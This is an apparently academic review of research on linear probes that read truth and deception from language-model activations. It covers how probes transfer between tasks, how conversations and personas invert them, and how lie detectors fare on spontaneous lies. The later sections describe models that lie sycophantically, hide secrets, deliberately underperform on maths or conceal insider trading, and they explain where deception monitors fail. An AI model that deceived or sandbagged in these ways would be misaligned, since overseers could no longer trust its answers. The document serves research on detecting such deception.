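| One fact | Madrid is in Spain. |
| Negation | Madrid is not in Peru. |
| Conjunction | Madrid is in Spain and Oslo is in Norway. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain: Madrid, Seville. |
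| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain: Madrid, Rome, Seville, Oslo, Lima. |
| Double counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain and 1 in Peru: Madrid, Rome, Seville, Oslo, Lima, Cairo. |
| Arithmetic, one to three operations | (20 + 15) − 4 = 31 |

All the city tasks rely on the same kind of knowledge, so harder tasks differ from easier ones mainly in what the model has to do with the facts.

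When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same task, it was almost perfect on the first four tasks. The AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8 when the list grew from two cities to three, then hardly changed up to five. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, as in a conjunction, so it may only start counting at three.

Transfer between tasks was worse. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Training on harder examples didn't solve the problem in arithmetic either. A probe trained on problems with two operations stayed below 0.65 on problems with three.

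The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 means that the activations contained linearly readable information about truth that the two-city probe missed. The remaining gap, between 0.82 and 1.0, could mean that some of the information is absent, because a model that miscounts has no correct answer to represent. This is a guess, because Poulis and colleagues didn't check how often the model itself counted correctly. Harder statements are also longer, which may have contributed.

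The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. In one comparison, the model received either the bare statement or the statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For the three simplest tasks, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost perpendicular. At certain layers, probes trained on bare statements were much less accurate when the question was present.

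Instructions to assess the statement also made some truth directions more general. Without them, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic already had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks, but a probe trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred weakly. With them, the first probe's mean AUROC rose to 1.0 and the second's to 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes trained on counting.

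The full change in direction seems to need both a question asking the model to judge the statement and a position at which the model is about to answer. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions were again close to those from bare statements. A meaningless opening sentence followed by the same "Answer:" also changed the directions, but less than the question did, and it didn't improve transfer.

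### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Statements can also differ in what makes them true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five types:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as that A implies C if A implies B and B implies C
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
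- ethical, where the model calls a described action wrong or not wrong

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type of statement worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

The same probes failed on two datasets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both. To collect *sycophantic* lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model abandoned its first answer for the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a case where the user favoured the model's first answer, so the model agreed with the user in both. For *expectation-inverted* lies, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. False statements then counted as honest, because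 the user had asked for them, and true statements counted as lies.

On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked whether a statement fits the request would have an AUROC of 1. The probes' AUROC was 0.55, so they did neither reliably. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, which is consistent with it partly tracking literal truth with the sign reversed.

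Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the datasets, and it performed about as well on each as the best individual probe. "Truth" is a questionable name for what this probe measures, because it has to score a false statement as honest after the instruction to pretend and as dishonest everywhere else.

The gap between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods was smaller in base models, which haven't had the further training that produces a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, meaning they ranked about one in four pairs of a true statement and a lie in the wrong order. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the difference only when the researchers penalized large probe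 weights more strongly, so the effect depends partly on how the probe is fitted. Ying and colleagues suggest that the gap could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but this comparison doesn't test that explanation.

### Evidence for broad transfer

In some tests, truth probes have transferred across larger gaps than negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to compound statements. The AUROC was above 0.5 for every topic, and for three topics it was noticeably higher for statements joined by "and" than by "or". The probes also transferred to multiple-choice exam questions, where they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. Putting wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

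Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe with thousands of weights could find a "truth direction" even in a model whose own weights were random. The AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the pattern that the probes read came from training the language model.

They also used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. It accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. These figures imply that the probe accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so it clearly transferred to the new task but missed most errors.

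In an early survey of Llama-2-13b-chat, researchers combined eight ways of fitting a probe with 18 training datasets and ten layers, for about 1,500 probes. They compared each probe's accuracy on the other datasets with a benchmark set by training directly on those datasets. From layer 13 on, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the benchmark accuracy, and the best recovered 92.8%. Most of the probes that passed 80% also did better on a set of common misconceptions than a probe that detected likely-sounding text would.

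How impressive 80% is depends on how accurate direct training is. On two-choice questions, a probe that recovers 80% of direct-training accuracy is right 76% of the time if direct training reaches 95%, but only 50% of the time, the same as guessing, if direct training reaches 62.5%. The 18 datasets came from three earlier papers, and their transfer patterns clustered by paper, so question format probably mattered too.

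### What transfer says about a general direction

Ying and colleagues point out that a probe can fail to transfer even when a general truth direction exists, as in case A. Failed transfer shows only that the probe's training set didn't lead the fitting procedure to a general direction. They therefore reject the conclusion, which some researchers have drawn from failed transfer, that language models have several separate notions of truth.

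The opposite inference, from a successful joint probe to a general notion of truth, has a similar weakness. Suppose truth shifts the activations along a different axis in each subject:

| Subject | True | False | Score of geography probe, w = (1, 0, 0) | Score of joint probe, w = (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | ±1 | ±1 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | ±1 |
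| Medicine | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The joint probe, trained on geography and arithmetic, is perfect on both but no better than chance on medicine. Someone who tested it only on the first two subjects might mistake it for a general truth direction, because a probe for a direction shared by all subjects would score just as well on them. Distinguishing the two requires testing on a subject left out of the training data.

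A probe trained on one of the five truth types also works on the other four. The evidence for generalization to sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies is weaker, because the joint probe was trained on examples of both. Its success shows that one direction can fit all these datasets at once, but it is little evidence that the direction would work on a kind of lie that was absent from training.

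Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different scope by *concept erasure*, which removes the information that a probe uses. It replaces each activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. They trained a joint probe, erased its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this to get five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which worked across all the datasets. After they erased these directions and others that only some datasets share, new probes could still classify statements from the dataset they were trained on but were close to chance on the others.

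In a second experiment, the researchers erased all the information a linear probe could use to classify one truth type, then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still worked on the types they were trained on, but they transferred to only some of the remaining types. Before the erasure, probes had transferred well among all five.

The model's activations therefore contain some truth-related directions that work for all the tested datasets, some that work for several, and some that work for only one. Training a probe on one dataset can return any mixture of these, because nothing in the fitting procedure favours the widely shared ones. This can explain why some probes transfer and others fail. A measure of similarity between two probes that accounts for how the test data vary predicts their transfer almost perfectly.

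It is less clear whether the most general directions affect the model's own answers. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along different directions while it answered factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small. One explanation they offer is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, like (1, 1, 0) in the table, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

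Someone building a lie detector should still train it on varied data. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. But Ying and colleagues warn that no training set is guaranteed to cover new types of deception, and the table shows why adding a second subject may not help with a third.

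### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these tests assume that every statement is true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They labelled these statements "neither" because a model can't have learned anything about invented things.

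The study covered 16 language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its two-way probes had an added calibration step that let them abstain unless a statement's score was typical of exactly one class, true or false. They still often labelled "neither" statements true or false with confidence. An operator who uses such a probe to check medical advice could get a confident "true" for a claim about a drug that doesn't exist.

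A three-way classifier did much better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three probes, each to separate one class of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two, and combined their scores. They found that the "true" and "false" directions were not opposites and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0, 3), with equal numbers of each. Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites, but the difference between true statements and the rest, (1.5, −1.5), is perpendicular to the difference between false statements and the rest, (−1.5, −1.5). Directions like these therefore don't show that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical, though they can show that "neither" statements have their own place in the model's activations, which is enough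 to explain why two-way probes mishandle them.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same three subjects in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* to study how much a probe depends on its definition of "true". They relabelled the statements about invented entities as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. This changed the probe's judgements of 4.8% of true statements about cities, 12.2% of those about medicines, and 40.6% of those about word definitions. Relabelling fictional statements, such as one about SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom, changed fewer than 10% in every subject.

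Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content disrupts a model's representation of truth more than familiar fiction does. But the amount of relabelled data also differed. Invented statements were in the minority for cities, but for word definitions there were 3,500 statements about invented words and only 2,469 true ones, which probably inflated the 40.6% figure. This imbalance can't fully explain the results, because medicines had the smallest share of invented statements and still changed more than cities.

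### Correct and incorrect programs

Studies of correctness in computer code can use labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and then judge them by answering "Yes" or "No". They tried to predict whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. Their predictors included a linear probe on the activations and the probability the model assigned to its answer.

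They trained the probes on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on new problems, in the same language or in one of the other two. The AUROCs were:

| Target | Predictor | Qwen3-Coder-30B: same / other language | gpt-oss-20b: same / other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Probe | 0.878 / 0.790 | 0.859 / 0.693 |
| Program | Answer probability | 0.759 / 0.755 | 0.696 / 0.691 |
| Verdict | Probe | 0.761 / 0.668 | 0.774 / 0.668 |
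| Verdict | Answer probability | 0.644 / 0.643 | 0.542 / 0.536 |

When the language changed, the probes' performance fell by between 0.09 and 0.17, while the answer probability's performance hardly changed. For gpt-oss's verdicts, however, the answer probability stayed close to chance, and the probe was still much better after its drop.

Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the activations that controls the model's verdict. They copied a small part of the activations from one program's run into another's and searched for the six dimensions that most reliably transferred the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the score of a probe that read only these six dimensions fell from 0.758 to 0.728, a much smaller drop than the ordinary probe's. Probes on six random dimensions did far worse, so the benefit didn't come from using fewer dimensions. The method gave no consistent advantage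 for gpt-oss or for predicting program correctness.

Moving from contest problems to practical programming tasks hurt predictions of the verdict more than predictions of program correctness. The Qwen3-Coder probe's AUROC dropped from 0.699 to 0.480 for the verdict and from 0.844 to 0.656 for correctness. The latter is close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on the practical tasks.

Campos and colleagues traced much of the successful transfer to a proxy. A predictor can score well by recognising problems that the model tends to fail, even if it can't tell a good solution from a bad one. When they compared only programs written for the same problem, every method's AUROC for program correctness after a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64. A predictor that recognises difficult problems can help a developer decide which ones need extra testing, but it is little help in choosing among several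 attempts at the same problem.

### A probe for all truths

Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* shows that no truth probe can be correct on every sentence. The argument is adapted from Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. Any probe that labels each sentence TRUE or FALSE will mislabel "The probe labels this sentence FALSE," because that sentence is true if the probe labels it FALSE and false if the probe labels it TRUE.

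1. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong.
2. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong again.

The argument doesn't depend on how the probe works, so it also applies to nonlinear probes and probes trained on better data. Allowing scores between 0 and 1 avoids the contradiction in the simplest case. If "This sentence is not true" has truth score x, it must also have score 1 − x, and x = 0.5 satisfies both. But the contradiction returns with the sentence "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5".

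Jansma tested paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly, but its scores on the paradoxical ones followed no clear pattern. It classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference alone wasn't the problem.

The argument has almost no bearing on the failures described above, because it relies on a sentence about the probe's own output, and statements about cities, medicines or sums don't mention that output. A probe could be right about every ordinary statement and wrong only about sentences that mention its score. Jansma still considers truth probes useful, and compares the situation to mathematics, which undecidable statements have not seriously held back.

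## Truth directions inside a changing conversation

A truth probe can also fail on a question it scored correctly a few turns earlier, when only the preceding conversation has changed. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a statement and found that they generally changed truth probes' scores. This is reasonable if the earlier sentences are evidence, but the scores often also changed when the context was irrelevant to the statement's truth.

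*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports much larger changes, including reversals within a few turns.

### The factuality direction and its margin

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model. They collected generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The correct answer was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word. Then they fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual from non-factual answers, and tested it on the rest. Filling in the reply lets the regression score both answers, including the one the model would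 not have chosen.

To summarise the scores, they compute a margin. If φ(q, a) is the regression's score for answer a to question q, before the logistic function, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

summed over the questions. Here is an example with invented scores for two questions:

| Question | Before: factual / non-factual | Difference | After: factual / non-factual | Difference |
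|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through a vacuum? | 3 / −2 | 5 | −1 / 2 | −3 |
| Are you a large language model? | 2 / −1 | 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 |
| Margin | | 8 | | −2 |

A negative margin means that non-factual answers score higher overall, but the factual answer may still score higher on some questions, as it does on the second one here. Subtracting 4 from every score would leave the margin unchanged, but a fixed threshold would then reject more of the factual answers. In one of the conversations described below, all answers made a similar shift towards the non-factual side, and the order of factual and non-factual answers also reversed.

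### Opposite day

The researchers first put a short scripted exchange before the held-out questions. A user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model signals agreement by denying that it is opposite day. It then answers two sample questions incorrectly, saying in one answer that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

The announcement alone greatly reduced the separation between factual and non-factual answers, and the two examples reversed it. A direction fitted to ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both results recurred, with more noise, in another model, Qwen3 14B.

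Aliasing could explain this. In an ordinary prompt, the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, as on Jayabahu's ally trials, so the regression may have learned either one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the training questions, still labelled by fact, and refitted the regression. This favours a direction that ranks factual answers higher whether or not the prompt asks for them, and they used that direction in the experiments that followed.

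### What happened in longer conversations

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had produced them, though it had not. In one, from a 2024 paper that one of the researchers co-wrote, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At several points the researchers asked both the generic questions and questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

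The margin for generic questions stayed positive in both conversations, while the margin for topic questions became negative. People could dispute the factual labels for questions about consciousness, but the chakra conversation gave the same result with less ambiguous claims. The answers that Gemma itself preferred changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage it got right:

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
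|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The generic questions were stable partly because of how Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read. They tested held-out generic questions in several contexts, including the two conversations, which favours layers where those questions are stable. But the generic questions were more stable than the topic questions at every layer where factuality was readable, so the choice of layer doesn't explain that difference.

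Four variations help to narrow down the cause:

- **Gemma's own replies.** When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages as little as possible, the topic questions inverted again. Whether the model wrote the replies therefore seems to matter little.
- **An argument.** In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the factuality scores swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
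- **Science fiction.** After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores barely changed. They moved somewhat more after a story in which a model with Gemma's name becomes conscious, but still much less than in the conversations.
- **A correction.** At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin recovered only partly and stayed on the wrong side.

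The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may process context less well. Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent signals across the two answers to a question, didn't help either. Directions that worked in an empty prompt often did worse than chance after a conversation, sometimes even on generic questions.

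### Steering at different points

The factuality readout uses activations from an existing reply, so it can't show what controls the reply. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes", then added that direction to the activations.

With an empty prompt, this steering pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on all the questions. After the conversation about chakras, it pushed Gemma towards "No", but after the one about consciousness, it still pushed towards "Yes". Steering that passes a test in one long conversation may therefore not work as intended in another.

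Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, offer a possible explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and built directions for 33 pairs of opposites, such as good–bad and soft–hard, under each instruction. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 for the liberal persona, −0.47 for the conservative one, and close to zero without a persona. They then steered along one direction while the model rated words on another. Where the two personas' geometries differed, the side effects of steering tended to differ in the same way, with a correlation of 0.69. Steering along a fixed vector can therefore change an answer differently once the directions around it have moved. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the chakra conversation.

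### How context rotates a truth vector

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measure this movement for individual statements. They tell a model to support or refute a statement and record its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the activations for the false reply from those for the true one gives the statement's *truth vector*. They compute it once without context, v₀, and once with a relevant passage in the prompt, v₁, and compare the two by their angle and relative size:

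θ = arccos[v₁·v₀ / (|v₁||v₀|)] and |v₁|²/|v₀|².

Suppose v₀ = (2, 0) and v₁ = (1.2, 1.6). Both have length 2, so the passage hasn't changed the distance between the two replies. But the angle between the vectors is about 53° (cos θ = 0.6), so a readout fixed along v₀ now captures only 60% of that distance. At 90° it would capture none, and beyond 90° it would rank the replies in reverse.

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and the angle between them shrank considerably in the middle layers. In later layers it levelled off or grew again, depending on the model and the passages.

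Passages that contradict what a model learned in training rotated the vectors more than passages that agree with it. In Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, contradicting passages produced angles 13 to 22 degrees larger than various kinds of irrelevant text did. Agreeing passages produced angles that ranged from 10 degrees smaller to 2 degrees larger than those for irrelevant text. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge and the passage compete in the later layers. They also caution that the dataset was designed for larger models, so theirs may have lacked some of the knowledge the passages were meant to contradict.

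This geometry could explain why a conversation most disturbs questions on its own topic, but it is weaker evidence about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. Each truth vector is the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, with its sign set by whether the statement is true. That sign is the same with and without the passage, so it cancels in θ, and swapping every true and false label would leave the angles unchanged. The angles show that context changes how the model represents the choice between supporting and refuting a statement, but not whether its assessment of the statement has changed.

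### Did the model's own assessment change?

The most literal reading is that a conversation persuades the model, which then represents the claim as true because it now treats the claim as true. Consistent with this, Gemma's answers about chakras went from mostly right to entirely wrong. Schouten and colleagues also found that moving a premise along a truth direction can affect where a related conclusion falls, which suggests that the model uses such directions to draw inferences.

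But an assessment that reverses every time the other side of an argument speaks is hardly settled. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for more durable changes. They induced 15 historical personas in Llama 3.3 70B, including Darwin, and scored claims the persona would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert such a claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

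| Training | Rise in the false claims' scores | Stood by them | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers per persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice, which made the model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, and its score is for those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Prompting alone made the model adopt its persona in every identity check, but it too changed the truth scores little. Training can therefore change something that behaves like the model's own assessment, whereas a prompted role usually doesn't. The same tests after a chakra-style conversation would show whether its effect is more like that of training or of a prompted role, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't run them.

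### Does the direction follow the current role?

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the representations follow the role the model is playing, without a deeper change in its knowledge. This fits the results from the argument, where the model's role alternates, and from the stories, where the model is only the author. It also fits the similar results for replayed and self-generated conversations, since the model has the same role in both.

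Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes without any persona and found the same division between general and role-specific questions. On ordinary facts, the probes stayed accurate under both political personas, except for one that fell from 97% to 88%. On contested claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative one. Some conservative claims, such as denials of climate change, scored as untrue even under the conservative persona, where the model also rarely endorsed them.

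Political personas moved the scores a lot, while historical ones hardly did. One possible reason is that a model's representations of contested political claims may be less stable than its representations of facts of physics. Another is that the studies read different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read the token just before the model's reply, where they found the largest persona effects. Averaging over the tokens after the system prompt roughly halved the changes in geometry. The persona may therefore affect the model's upcoming reply more than its representation of the statement.

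### Did the probe track the expected answer all along?

The simplest explanation of the first opposite-day result is that the direction measured which reply the prompt called for, and the model's representation of truth did not change. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) could predict a model's "True" or "False" reply from its activations under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They conclude that the factual signal survives the instruction to deceive. But under that instruction the requested reply is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for either one also predicts the other when its sign is reversed.

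A related proxy is the answer the model sticks to. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a correctness probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, froze it, and had a user ask the same questions again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied. On held-out questions, the pattern did not hold up in four of the six models.

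The direction refitted with opposite-day examples still inverted in the conversations, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. But the refit removes only one proxy. A person who gives wrong answers on opposite day still knows the right ones, so in all the training examples the factual answer was also the one the speaker would sincerely accept. In the chakra conversation, those two answers differ. The refitted direction could have tracked the speaker's sincere view from the start, in which case the role reading and the proxy reading describe the same thing.

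### Experiments that could separate the explanations

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come closest to a decisive test. They define a model's *default belief* as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They then prompted three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, and put both the factual answer and the character's answer into the same character's mouth. The system prompt therefore couldn't reveal which answer was which.

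They also pitted truth against single proxies. In one test, a character privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with this. In another, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeys it. The AUROCs for ranking factual answers higher in Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Probe's training data | Both answers from one character | Character's private belief | Formatting rule |
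|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The characters' beliefs mostly didn't affect the first probe, but it nearly always gave a higher score to the answer that obeyed the formatting rule. Adding the forced wrong answers fixed this. On Gemma 3 27B, the main model in Lampinen and colleagues' study, the second probe's AUROC also stayed at 0.900 or higher when both answers came from one character. So that model can represent its default belief in a linearly readable way while playing a character who rejects it.

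Lampinen and colleagues added forced wrong answers to their training data too, but their direction still inverted. The second probe's training data also included negated statements, and that probe read the token that ends the reply instead of the answer word. The tests in the table were single questions under a system prompt, with no long conversation beforehand. Any of these differences could explain the different results, and applying both probes to both sets of prompts would show which.

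To separate the three explanations directly, a researcher could take topic questions that invert after a conversation and vary who answers and what the instructions reward:

| Who answers, and how | Assessment changed | Readout follows the role | Readout follows the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character, normally | Inverted | Inverted | Inverted |
| The character, rewarded for saying what it doesn't believe | Inverted | Inverted | Not inverted |
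| A new speaker who took no part in the conversation | Inverted | Not inverted | Not inverted |

The reward in the middle row should use wording that wasn't in the probe's training data, because otherwise the probe may have learned to handle that particular instruction. The correction at the end of the chakra conversation resembles the last row, and its partial recovery falls between the predictions. However, the critic in that conversation was the same speaker reviewing its own replies, so it didn't fully leave the role.

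A researcher could also fit a probe on topic questions from many conversations and test it on held-out conversations. If the probe ranked the factual answers higher, the model would still be representing which answers are factual after the original direction had inverted.

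## Deception probes on lies they were not trained on

A probe that ranks factual answers above non-factual ones isn't necessarily a lie detector, because "lie" can refer to three different properties. A statement can be false, the model can represent it as false, and the model can intend to mislead someone. Any two of these can come apart:

| What the model does | False | Represented as false | Intended to mislead |
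|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong capital because it learned the wrong one | Yes | No | No |
| Writes a requested bedtime story in which the moon is made of cheese | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertises a crashed car by mentioning only that it passed its last inspection | No | No | Yes |

The wrong capital separates falsehood from belief, the story separates belief from intent, and the car separates falsehood from intent.

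Researchers differ on what counts as the behavior a deception probe should detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call a statement a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on *strategic deception*, where a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. They argue that existing test sets rarely contain clear examples of it. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice may have learned to do so automatically, without trying to influence what Alice believes. A prompt meant to make a model lie can also change what the model believes, making its reply sincere.

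Labels for belief can be wrong too. Researchers have trained some test models to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. Cooney and colleagues gave such models tasks that depend on the user's gender without asking about it, such as translating a sentence into a language with gendered grammar. One earlier model, supposed to believe that its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. If a lie detector fails on that model, the reason may be that the model doesn't hold the belief it is supposed to be hiding.

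### Training on contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, reported the most encouraging result. They wrote the same simple factual statement as the model's reply to two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" but not the rest of the sentence. Because the words were the same under both instructions, the probe could not learn from the text of the reply.

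They tested the probe on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on an evaluation, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. These scenarios are very different from the simple factual statements it was trained on, so the probe must have learned something fairly general. The detection rates are less certain. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

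The training label was the instruction, which differs from all three properties in the table. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this kind of probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test, a prompt told the model to speak for Boeing and protect its reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, it partly tracks the prescribed answer, as the ally-fitted probes did in the ally and rival game.

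### Lies that nobody asked for

Usually nobody tells a deployed model to deceive, so a useful probe has to work on spontaneous lies. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two settings in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, and a user asked about the fact. Instructed prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Spontaneous prompts only gave it a reason to deceive, and another language model judged the replies. The AUROCs for telling honest from deceptive replies were:

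| Trained on | Tested on instructed | Tested on spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies was good but not perfect, and the 0.918 is for the best of several token positions. Transfer was much worse when the classifier also had to identify the type of deception. When trained on instructed lies, it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. When trained on spontaneous lies, it recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

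One explanation for this asymmetry is that an instructed example contains both an order to deceive and a deceptive reply, so a probe can learn to recognise either. A spontaneous example has no such order, so the probe has to use the reply, and instructed lies contain deceptive replies too. Luikham suggests two other explanations. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, and their noisier labels may make a probe less likely to rely on details of one setting. The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. The directions therefore overlap, but a probe that follows one will partly miss the other.

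Models can also learn to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a habit of deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. The models discussed the secret openly in their chain of thought, the text they write before answering, and then denied it in the answer. This is better evidence of what a model believes than most earlier test models offer. A probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies and 0.75 on these trained ones. A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Cooney and colleagues fitted new probes for every model, so reusing an old direction on a changed model doesn't explain the drop.

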